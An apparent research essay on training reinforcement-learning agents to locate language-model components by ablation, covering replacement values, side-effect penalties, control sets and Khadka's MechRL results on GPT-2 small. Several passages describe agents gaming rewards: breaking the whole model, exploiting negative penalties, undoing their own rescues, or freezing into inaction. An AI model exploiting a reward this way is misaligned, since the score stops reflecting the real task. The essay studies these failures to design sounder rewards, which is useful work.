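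Sun and colleagues hid the relevant part of the prompt from the network to block a shortcut. Otherwise, the network could have checked whether the prompt was about the target attribute, patched something with a large effect if it was, and patched nothing if it wasn't. That would have scored well on both Cause and Iso without locating anything. An agent that ablates components could take the same shortcut if it could choose a different set for each input, so it should have to commit to one list before anyone runs the target and control tests.

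Of these methods, HyperDAS comes closest to taking a description and returning a location, but I don't think its scores are enough to tell whether the locations are right.

A model should store a fact in the same place whether the experimenter is reading the fact or overwriting it. But on cities, the better-scoring version of HyperDAS read from the last token of the name and usually wrote to the token before that. When Sun and colleagues trained a version to treat both prompts alike, the score of the single network for all types fell to 54.8%, barely better than doing nothing. RAVEL holds back entities and wordings for testing but never attributes, so its scores don't show how HyperDAS would handle a description it had not trained on. A person also still chooses the layer, and the output is a set of directions at a token, which an agent would have to translate into components before it could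 ablate them.

### How finely to divide the model

Someone also has to decide what counts as one removable part before the search starts. This choice determines how many options the agent has and limits how precise an ablation can be.

| Removable parts | Model | Number | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | GPT-2 small | 156 | 12,090 |
| Connections between them | GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 528 million |
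| MLP neurons | GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 679 million |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Pythia-70M | about 590,000 | 174 billion |

The agent needs to test pairs because a backup component's effect only appears when it is ablated together with the component it backs up. Testing every pair of heads and MLP layers is feasible. For neurons, researchers normally estimate each one's effect with gradients and keep only a shortlist, which risks discarding dormant backups before any pairs are tested.

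Coarser parts make the search easier but cause worse side effects. For example, a head might supply the subject's number to the components that determine verbs and the components that determine pronouns. Ablating the head breaks both. Cutting only its connections to the verb components spares the pronouns, unless the verb components also do other work, in which case the agent would need to go down to neurons or features. If the list contains connections, the ablation needs to remove exactly those connections. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, a common shortcut, inflated the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

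In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the side effects directly, on six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect as the example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. When the parts were heads and MLP layers, the task's circuit was stable, containing a median of 89% of each example's circuit. But it was hardly specific to the task, since ablating it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With a second way of estimating effects, the gap was 5.4 points.

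The pattern reversed for neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but only about 4% of each example's circuit belonged to the shared list. An agent that searches over neurons may therefore find a precise set that covers only part of the behaviour.

Whole MLP layers cause much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B they are about 4% of the parts but up to 41% of a circuit. An agent that can ablate them will often find that doing so breaks the target along with everything else. Restricting the agent to attention heads avoids this but misses whatever the MLP layers contribute. Neither of Li and Subramani's methods penalised damage to other tasks, so their results show what happens without a control set. A search with such a penalty might find a more specific group of heads.

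### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Until recently, neurons looked like a poor choice because circuits made of them were very large. In Marks and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 learned features (including some error terms) explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this gap to how earlier work had defined a neuron. An MLP layer computes a long list of activations and then mixes them into a shorter output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of this output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, which made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with RelP, a method that estimates every neuron's effect in one backward pass by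 treating the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers.

They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of the four agreement structures and tested them on 40 more. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. A circuit of about 200 was close to both sufficient and necessary, since it reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb on its own, and ablating it removed nearly all of that preference. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the search had no partner sentences, which matters for descriptions without natural partners.

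The experiment measured only agreement and did not test what else those 200 neurons do. Li and Subramani's results are the better guide to that. The attention heads also kept running throughout, so a neuron circuit leaves out how information moves between words.

A second experiment came closer to starting from a description. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. Arora and colleagues say such a circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and an agent that returned 257 unlabelled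 neurons would leave its user with the same problem.

### A person picks the features

Marks and colleagues used learned features in a way that skips part of the test-writing. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. They wanted it to use profession instead, without training examples of female professors or male nurses.

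The search found 67 features that influenced the classifier's decisions. A person looked at the text that activated each feature, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set with men and women in both jobs. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and job.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
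|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by a person's judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated by their measured effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The person did as well as a ranking that had access to the balanced data, and better on the worst group. They applied the description ("use profession, not gender") by reading the features, without target or control sets. An agent built on a language model could conceivably read the features instead, but the balanced set would still be needed to check whether it had read them correctly.

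The same procedure failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. That comparison used the older definition of a neuron, so it may underrate neurons. To use learned features, someone must first train sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the model's activity imperfectly. In this study they missed 1% to 15% of its variance, and whatever is in that missing part is not on the list of things an agent can ablate.

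### What to put in a removed part's place

An ablated part still has to output something, and the choice of replacement output can change which parts look important. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried, and only this harm reflects what the part contributed. Spoofing happens when the replacement carries wrong information and later parts act on it. Suppose a model relies on one part to choose between two answers and is normally certain of the right one. If the part's information is simply removed, the model can split its probability evenly, and the KL divergence from its normal output is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the replacement makes the model certain of the wrong answer, the divergence is infinite.

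Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the full model's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L is the KL divergence between them. The best constant, a*, is the value of a that minimises the average of L over inputs. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular input. On average, it does no more damage than zero, the mean, or values drawn at random from other inputs. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

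The value used to replace a part's output can change the ranking. Suppose head A outputs +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, while head B always outputs about 5 and later parts have come to depend on that. Setting A to zero removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas setting B to zero removes no information but disrupts everything downstream, so zero ablation may rank B above A. Fixing B at 5 changes almost nothing, so A then ranks above B. B's mean would work too, but the mean works less well for a part that outputs either 0 or 10, because later parts may never have received a 5.

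On IOI, Li and Janson compared the methods across all 156 heads and MLP layers. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They also ranked the parts by each method and by patching in matched sentences. The rank correlation with patching was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. An agent trained on zero ablations would therefore learn to prefer noticeably different parts from one trained on matched sentences.

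The choice of replacement also affects how good a known circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search found a circuit with 29% less loss than the hand-made IOI circuit, and this was the best it found at that size. Under the other methods they tried, even circuits smaller than the hand-made one had 84% to 85% less loss than it did. Some results are less sensitive to the replacement. For example, Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

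Optimal ablation is hard to combine with a step-by-step search. The best constant for one part depends on which others are off, so an agent that ablates one more part at each step would have to relearn the constants every time. Li and Janson considered this impractical for ACDC, which also removes things one at a time. An agent could use constants learned in advance with the rest of the model intact, but they would no longer be optimal once several parts were off. Constants learned from the target inputs alone may also be badly wrong for ordinary text, in which case some of the side effects measured on the control set would come from the replacement rather than the loss of the part. Learning the constants on a mixture of target and control inputs should reduce this problem, but they would fit the target less closely.

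## Writing a reward that counts damage to everything else

An agent rewarded only for damaging the target behaviour can score well by breaking the whole model, for instance by ablating GPT-2 small's first MLP layer. Fine-tuning can cause similar damage. For example, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small solely to make toxic text less likely. The average toxicity of its replies to toxic prompts, rated by a classifier from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.015, but its cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose from 4.3 to 15.3. Giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would produce a cross-entropy of ln 50,257, or 10.8, so the fine-tuned model was worse than random guessing.

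### Subtracting the damage

The obvious remedy is to measure the damage on unrelated text and subtract it. The first version of Khadka's MechRL, which ablated attention heads, used a contrastive reward of this kind:

r = (fall in the target's logit difference) − w × (rise in cross-entropy on ordinary text)

Khadka's formula has no weight, which is the same as setting w = 1. The ordinary text came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each action needs one forward pass on the target prompts and another on the ordinary text, so counting side effects doubles the number of forward passes in the search.

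Here is an invented example, for a behaviour with a logit difference of 4.0 in the intact model:

| Ablation | Fall in target | Rise in control loss | r at w = 0 | r at w = 0.2 | r at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.9 |
| Head B | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| A layer the whole model needs | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | −3.0 |

Without a penalty, breaking the model earns the highest reward. A penalty weight of w = 0.2 is enough to prevent this, but head B still scores higher than head A. B lowers the target by 0.4 more than A and raises control loss by 1.4 more, so the two score equally at w = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and A scores higher above that.

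The first term has its own flaw, because the logit difference can fall below zero. Wang and colleagues' swapped-name experiment on the IOI circuit left the model favouring the wrong name, and that result would get a higher reward than removing the preference altogether. If the aim is to find what the behaviour depends on, the reward should stop increasing once the logit difference reaches zero.

### What the weight has to do

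Khadka acknowledges that the two terms are in different units. The logit difference is measured at the one position where the behaviour happens, while cross-entropy is averaged over every token of the control text. The weight therefore has to convert between the two scales as well as express how much side effects matter. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the weight on a side-effect penalty generally has both roles.

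One conversion rate won't suit every behaviour. Suppose the model has a second behaviour with a logit difference of 8.0, which heads A and B lower by 6.0 and 6.8. If they damage the control text as much as before, B now earns more reward than A up to w = 0.57. At w = 0.4, an agent trained on both behaviours would therefore get more reward for choosing A on the first behaviour and B on the second, even though B does more damage to ordinary text. Dividing each fall by the behaviour's original logit difference solves this, since A then removes 75% of either behaviour and B removes 85%.

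In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoided the conversion by measuring both terms as a rise in cross-entropy. To find the attention heads that matter for hard reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they zeroed each of its 784 heads in turn and computed the rise on 50 olympiad-style problems minus half the rise on 50 one-step sums. They needed the subtraction because the rises on the two sets were correlated, at about 0.75. A few heads with very large rises produced most of that correlation, and its 95% interval ran from 0.18 to 0.92.

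The exact weight of the penalty made only a moderate difference to which heads were listed. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on either. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.75 or 1 gave lists whose overlap with the original was 0.69 to 0.82. Removing the penalty lowered the overlap to 0.48.

A penalty weight of w = 0.5 can still favour heads that damage everything. A head that raises both losses by 6 scores 6 − 3 = 3, while a head that raises only the hard-problem loss, by 2, scores 2. Chen and colleagues found such a head in the first layer. It scored 4.8 times as high as the next best, with extreme rises on both sets, and they removed it by hand as a bottleneck for the whole model. An agent trained on the same score would probably have chosen it first. When both terms are in the same units, equal damage to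 both sets cancels out only at w = 1.

Scoring heads one at a time also gives little information about what they do together. When Chen and colleagues zeroed all 46 of the remaining heads at once, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 81.2% to 0.2%, and on the three benchmarks they tested, 73% to 88% of the answers were too garbled to mark. They concluded that the heads are critical to producing mathematics at all, not that they form a circuit for reasoning. An agent's penalty should therefore be measured with all the heads it selects ablated together, since adding up the damage from each head could miss their combined effect.

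### Damage that cancels out

An ablation can also lower the loss on control text, which makes the penalty negative and raises the reward. At w = 1, ablating a head unrelated to the target adds 0.1 to the reward if it lowers the control loss by 0.1. With enough such heads, the agent could collect reward without finding any component behind the target behaviour.

Counting every improvement as zero prevents this, but only if you do so before averaging. Suppose an ablation raises the loss on one text by 0.5 and lowers it on another by 0.5. The average change is zero, so the ablation looks harmless. Setting the improvement to zero first gives an average of 0.25. The same cancellation happens between tokens within a text.

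KL divergence from the original model avoids the problem because it is never negative. An identity in *DV-Lens* (2026) relates it to cross-entropy:

change in cross-entropy = KL(p‖q) + Σ (pᵥ − yᵥ) × (change in the logit of v)

Here p and q are the model's probabilities before and after the ablation, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and yᵥ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The sum can be positive or negative, so it can cancel the KL term. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.45 and "the" 0.05, and an ablation swaps the last two probabilities. If "Mary" is correct, cross-entropy doesn't change, because the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln 9 ≈ 0.88 and the sum is −0.88.

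With a lot of text, the sum mostly averages out, so the two measures agree, provided the model's probabilities match how often each token really comes next. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) found something similar when comparing ways to choose which layers to patch between a teacher model and a student model. Choosing by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, worked somewhat less well overall than choosing by KL divergence but gave similar results on classification tasks.

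During training, however, an agent will usually see only a small batch of control text after each action. In a small batch the sum is mostly noise, especially for mild ablations. If an ablation shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the signal (the KL divergence) grows with ε² while the noise grows with ε, so making the shift ten times smaller shrinks the signal a hundredfold but the noise only tenfold. Ranking heads whose ablation has mild effects by cross-entropy on a few texts would therefore be close to ranking them at random.

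A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. Accuracy on standard tests usually changed by no more than 2%, but in some cases as many as 13.6% of the answers had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Perplexity has the same weakness, because tokens that become less likely offset tokens that become more likely. When they compressed a model by dropping its last layers, which is a large ablation, the share of switched answers grew almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped, while accuracy barely changed. They recommend reporting KL divergence from the original model as well. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour KL divergence for comparing a model's full output, as opposed to its performance on one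 task.

KL divergence can still mislead when the control set mixes different kinds of text. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise damaged copies of 19 models. For a given KL divergence, the number of changed tokens varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text, because a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate the average. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability (0.4 in the "Mary" example), was much more consistent, and the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times its value. When Felicio compared damaged copies across different models and texts, using KL divergence to judge which copy was less damaged gave the wrong answer in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

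Total variation therefore seems better for comparing damage to prose with damage to, say, arithmetic. However, the damage Felicio studied included removing whole layers but not single heads, and the ratio fell below 1 on code for two models added later. Total variation also can't exceed 1 for any token, so unlike KL divergence, it hardly distinguishes a bad prediction from a disastrous one.

### Harm to one text in a thousand

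An average over the control set can hide severe damage to a small part of it. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on one text in 1,000 and leaves the others alone. Each correct token in that text becomes about 55 times less likely, but the mean loss rises by only 0.004. At w = 1, lowering the target by another 0.01 would outweigh that increase. If the agent sees 50 random texts after each action, 95% of the batches won't include the damaged text.

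Two edits to Marks and colleagues' professor-and-nurse classifier gave the same overall accuracy, but their accuracy on the worst group differed by 13 percentage points.

There are at least three ways to combine the fall in the target with the damage:

- A weighted penalty subtracts w times the average damage.
- A hard limit rejects any ablation whose average damage exceeds a set amount, then picks the largest fall in the target.
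- A worst-group penalty divides the control set into groups and subtracts w times the damage to whichever group suffers most.

They can disagree. The table adds a head C to the earlier example and splits the control set into three equal groups.

| Head | Fall in target | Web text | Code | Pronouns | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
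| C | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A weighted penalty with w = 1 gives C a score of 3.0 and A a score of 2.9, so C wins despite the harm to pronouns. C also wins under a hard limit of 0.3 on the average. The worst-group penalty gives A 2.9 and C 2.6, so A wins.

With a weighted penalty, a large enough fall in the target can outweigh any amount of damage. A hard limit prevents that, but someone has to know where to set it, and damage within the limit isn't penalised. Head A lowers the target by 3.0 and does 0.1 of damage, but with a limit of 0.3, an agent would prefer a head that lowers the target by 3.01 and does 0.3 of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, think hard limits work well when people know exactly what the agent must avoid but are too inflexible as a general rule. A steep penalty that starts only beyond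 a threshold is a compromise, and Khadka's later reward for pruning connections uses one.

Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be read as enforcing an implied limit. But some limits have no matching weight, because the agent can't select part of a head. Suppose it must choose between A, B and a third head that lowers the target by 3.1 and does 0.8 of damage. Under a hard limit of 1.0 on damage, the agent picks the third head. Under a weighted penalty, the third head beats A only if the weight w is below 0.14 and beats B only if w is above 0.43, so the agent doesn't pick it at any weight. As w rises, the agent switches directly from B to A.

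A worst-group penalty protects only the groups its designer defines. If one of them can't be separated from the target, as with a city's country and its language in *RAVEL*, that group will determine the penalty every time and the agent will learn nothing about the others. Small groups also cause problems because their measurements are noisy, and taking the maximum tends to select the noisiest one. I would prefer a weighted penalty on the average plus a separate limit for each group. I would report inseparable groups but leave them out of the reward.

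### Twelve connections in GPT-2

Li and colleagues' 2023 search for the source of toxic text used no agent, but it had to balance the same two things. As in Davies and colleagues' search for arithmetic components, they gave each part (here, each of GPT-2 small's 11,611 connections) a number between 0 and 1, tuned the numbers by gradient descent and rounded them at the end. The search minimised

loss = L(ordinary text) − α × L(toxic text) + λ(t) × (amount ablated)

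L is cross-entropy. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text was comments from 4chan, an online forum, that a classifier had rated above 0.9 for toxicity. With α = 0.2, a rise of 1 in L on ordinary text cancels a rise of 5 on toxic text. This corresponds to w = 5 in the notation above, ten times the weight in *CircuitLens*. The factor λ(t) grew during training so that the search could first find ablations that worked and then undo the unnecessary ones. The published formula for GPT-2 sums the connections kept rather than those ablated, but this looks like a mistake, since the paper's text describes a penalty on ablations.

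| Version of GPT-2 small | Toxicity of replies | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections ablated (zero) | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections ablated (mean) | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
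| Fine-tuned on toxic text only | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Ablating 12 connections cut the toxicity of the replies by about a quarter and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.016. On prompts that had drawn highly toxic replies from the original model, average toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Some of that drop may be chance, because prompts picked for an extreme result tend to give a milder one next time.

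In the version with 84 ablations (α = 0.15), the objective without its size penalty improved by 0.075 on held-out text. All of that improvement came from ordinary text, where the damage term was negative. Judged by the loss, toxic text became slightly more likely, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Yet the model's replies were less toxic than with 12 ablations. The loss on other people's toxic comments was therefore a poor guide to the toxicity of the model's own replies, and an agent rewarded on that loss could easily have missed a useful ablation.

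A control set of plain web pages would have missed the damage to the model fine-tuned on both kinds of text. This model almost never wrote toxic replies, and its loss on ordinary text was lower than the original's. But when toxic text came first, its loss on the ordinary text that followed rose from 4.6 to 7.4. Li and colleagues had included this test because they thought edits of this kind were likely to break the model's ability to predict ordinary text after toxic text.

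Li and colleagues' definition of success requires that no behaviour completely distinct from the target gets worse. This resembles a worst-group requirement in which each other behaviour is a group, but the loss they minimised measures those behaviours only through an average over web pages. Some web pages contain toxic text, so this term partly rewards the model for keeping the behaviour that the loss's second term is meant to remove. Li and colleagues argue that ablation handles this conflict better than fine-tuning because a few ablations can't memorise individual examples.

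In a second experiment, the researchers removed a small image classifier's ability to recognise one handwritten digit, using 30 examples of it. Cutting every connection into the output for that digit would have been an easy solution, so they blocked it by merging the ten digits into five pairs, with one output for each pair. Ablating 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on the target digit to 21%, where chance is 20%, while accuracy on the other inputs fell from 99% to 97%. An agent searching for components could take the same kind of shortcut, and making the target and a control task share an output is a good way to prevent it.

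One limitation listed in the study is its use of zeros and averages as replacement values. Li later worked on this problem with Janson in the optimal ablation method described in the previous section. In 2026, *CircuitLens* and the first version of MechRL also subtracted damage on control inputs from damage to a target, and MechRL used the result to train an agent.

### Penalties for agents that act in a world

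Researchers in reinforcement learning were already studying side effects in agents that move around simulated worlds. An agent told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way. Krakovna and colleagues write the reward as

reward = r(state, action) − β × d(new state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state that the agent's effects are measured against, d is the distance from it, and β does the same job as w.

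The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer. If the baseline is the world's starting state, some of the penalties teach the agent to take the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a second test world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a side effect, and under many versions of the penalty the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third option, comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

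The sushi problem can't occur in a search for components, because a frozen network changes only when the agent ablates something. Its starting state and its state without the agent are therefore both the original model. The agent may still do the equivalent of putting the vase back. If it can restore components, is rewarded once for breaking the target behaviour and is penalised for damage at every step, it gains by restoring everything afterwards. Scoring only the final set of ablated components removes that incentive.

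If KL divergence measures the damage, comparing each step with the one before can undercount it. Suppose ten ablations each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and each produces a KL divergence of 0.001 from the previous step. The penalties add up to 0.01. But the total shift is ten times as large as each single shift, and KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the divergence from the original model is about 0.1, ten times the total penalty. Penalising each step by the increase in KL divergence from the original model fixes this, because the increases add up to the full divergence.

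The measures of distance carry over less well. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measures the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. It is designed to catch irreversible harm such as a broken vase, but an ablation can be reversed by switching the component back on. Unless the measure also counts the time this takes, the penalty would be zero for every ablation. If ablations are permanent within a search, each one rules out half of the remaining combinations, whichever component it removes. The penalty would then depend only on how many components the agent had ablated, not on how much damage that did.

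Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, is closer to a control set. It penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue a list of other goals. Even goals chosen at random worked, and five were enough, apparently because actions that affect one goal tend to affect many. The correlation in *CircuitLens* suggests that broad damage to a network would likewise show up on almost any control task. Damage to one narrow ability probably wouldn't, so an agent that searches for components still needs carefully chosen controls.

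Relative reachability in its standard form counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction. Which is better for ablation depends on the purpose. If the aim is to locate components, an improvement on the control text should count against an ablation, because it is still a change to something other than the target. Someone who wants to edit the model would welcome the improvement. Neither approach identifies which changes are harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste, and which therefore produces a little toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless waste. KL divergence has the same problem, since it can penalise replacing "big" with "large" as much as replacing "safe" with "unsafe".

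### When doing nothing pays best

A large penalty can make inaction the best policy. In *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of the other goals. The scaled penalty for that step is λ, the penalty weight. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a harder test, based on a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and an agent can wreck them just by walking past. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gradually raising λ to 0.1 during training. On the task they used for tuning, their agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

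A separate sweep, in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, found no good setting for its simpler penalty. In a task that involved removing patterns, the penalty made little difference until λ reached about 0.35, and then performance collapsed before side effects fell. In a task that involved creating patterns, every trained agent scored worse than one that did nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that if someone lowers λ in fixed steps until the agent starts to act, the agent may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

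*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of tool-using language-model agents in evaluations rather than in training. One exception is *RLVP* (2026), in which a penalty for harmful actions made them about six times rarer with no clear loss in task success. But the model seldom completed the tasks even without the penalty, so there was little success to lose. In *RLNVR* (2025), by contrast, several penalties together outweighed the typical reward, and the language model learned to repeat its prompt because that was the safest thing to do. The same could happen to an agent that receives a separate penalty for every control group.

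An agent that ablates nothing scores zero on the contrastive reward. Ablating head A in the earlier example scores above zero for any w below 30, but the range of useful weights is much narrower for components that back each other up. Suppose ablating either of two heads alone lowers the target by 0.1 and raises the control loss by 0.2, while ablating both lowers the target by 3.0 and raises the control loss by 0.4. Ablating both scores above zero for any w below 7.5, but the first ablation alone does so only if w is below 0.5. At w = 1, ablating either head alone scores −0.1, so an agent that has not yet tried both together may learn to stop immediately. Starting with a small weight and raising it during training, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife, would give the agent a chance to discover the pair before the penalty discourages the first ablation.

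## Training an agent to ablate one attention head at a time

The first version of Khadka's MechRL, from May 2026, trained one policy on two behaviours of GPT-2 small, IOI and induction. Induction means continuing a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "blue lamp" and later reaches "blue" again, a model that does induction predicts "lamp". Much of this behaviour comes from induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

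The policy had to find single heads whose ablation earned a high reward. This is much easier than returning a circuit, and anyone can check the answers by ablating each head in turn.

### What happens in an episode

Each episode lasts 50 steps and covers one behaviour, either induction or IOI. The agent's input includes a label for the behaviour. Each episode uses freshly generated prompts, so the agent can't succeed by memorising sentences. At each step, the agent picks one of the 144 heads. GPT-2 then runs with that head ablated, once on the prompts and once on ordinary text. The agent receives the contrastive reward from the previous section, which is the damage to the behaviour minus the unweighted damage to the ordinary text.

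Each ablation applies to one head in an otherwise intact model, so earlier choices don't change the reward for later ones. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a bandit problem. The agent has to find the best of several options with unknown payoffs, and planning ahead helps only in deciding which options still need trying.

Fresh prompts also change only the sentences, not the model, so the best head for IOI in one episode will nearly always be the best head in the next. A policy could therefore do well by memorising two lists of heads, one for each label.

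### Matching a search that tries every head

The natural baseline is an exhaustive search, which ablates each of the 144 heads in turn and keeps the one with the highest reward. On IOI, Khadka's agent scored 2.976 and the exhaustive search scored 2.948. No head can score higher than the best head on the same prompts, so the agent's 1% lead must come from measuring the two on different prompts.

The agent learned which heads to try, even though its rewards were noisy because they were measured on new sentences each time. For comparison, picking 50 different heads at random would include the best one in only 50/144, or 35%, of episodes.

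This doesn't show that the task needs an agent. Trying all 144 heads takes 288 forward passes, two per head, which is very little computation for a model this small. A 50-step episode takes 100 passes, so the agent saves 188 per search, before counting its training, and exhaustive search had already found the answer for both behaviours. A larger model wouldn't change this much. Trying each of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads once would take 2,048 passes.

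### Which heads it found

Khadka compared the agent's top ten heads for each behaviour with heads that people had identified earlier. The last column below gives the chance that ten heads drawn at random would include at least as many of the previously identified heads.

| Hand-made set | Size | In the agent's top ten | Chance for ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition heads (IOI) | 4 | 3 | 0.1% |
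| Name Mover heads (IOI) | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Induction heads | 5 | 2 | 4% |

The S-Inhibition result is very unlikely to be luck, and the induction result is probably not luck either. But the agent's list contains none of the Name Movers, the heads that write the answer in IOI.

The Name Movers' backups are the most likely reason. Khadka says that ablating one Name Mover lowers the logit difference by 5%, but Wang and colleagues measured that drop after ablating all three together. On their sentences, 5% of the logit difference is about 0.18, so even an agent that ablated all three in one step would earn less than a tenth of what the best single head earned. To get a large reward from this part of the circuit, it would have to ablate the backups as well.

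The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, are easier to find because they act before the Name Movers, which are in layers 9 and 10. Their output reduces the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. Four of the eight backup heads attend to names much as the Name Movers do, so they probably depend on the same signal, and disrupting it would impair both the Name Movers and these backups. The compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured affects many heads in later layers. A reward based on single ablations will tend to favour heads that influence the answer through later heads over those that write it directly.

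The control term might instead have pushed the Name Movers off the list, since they also copy names in ordinary text and ablating one might raise the loss there. The best evidence comes from Wang (2026), a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used only the model's weights to measure how closely the directions each head writes to line up with the directions later heads read from, and sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into communities. One community of 30 heads contains two of the three Name Movers, and ablating all 30 together raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51. One head's share of that is likely to be small next to rewards of nearly 3. It could still matter near the bottom of the top ten, where a difference of a few hundredths of a point might be enough to remove a head with a tiny effect on the target.

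The reward also discourages ablating the two Negative Name Movers, so even an agent that scored perfectly on Khadka's reward would leave them out of its account of IOI. Ablating either head raises the logit difference, which the first term penalises. The second term also penalises ablating head 10.7, because McDougall and colleagues found that this head's suppression of repeated words lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. They warn that methods which look only for helpful components will miss heads like these.

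### The missing induction heads

Finding two of the five heads looks poor for a behaviour the agent had trained on. The five are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, and Wang's 2026 study lists the same set. Head 6.9 ranked only fifteenth in Khadka's exhaustive search, so a top ten that matched that search perfectly would also have left it out. The agent never picked head 6.9, although picking 50 different heads at random would include it in about a third of episodes.

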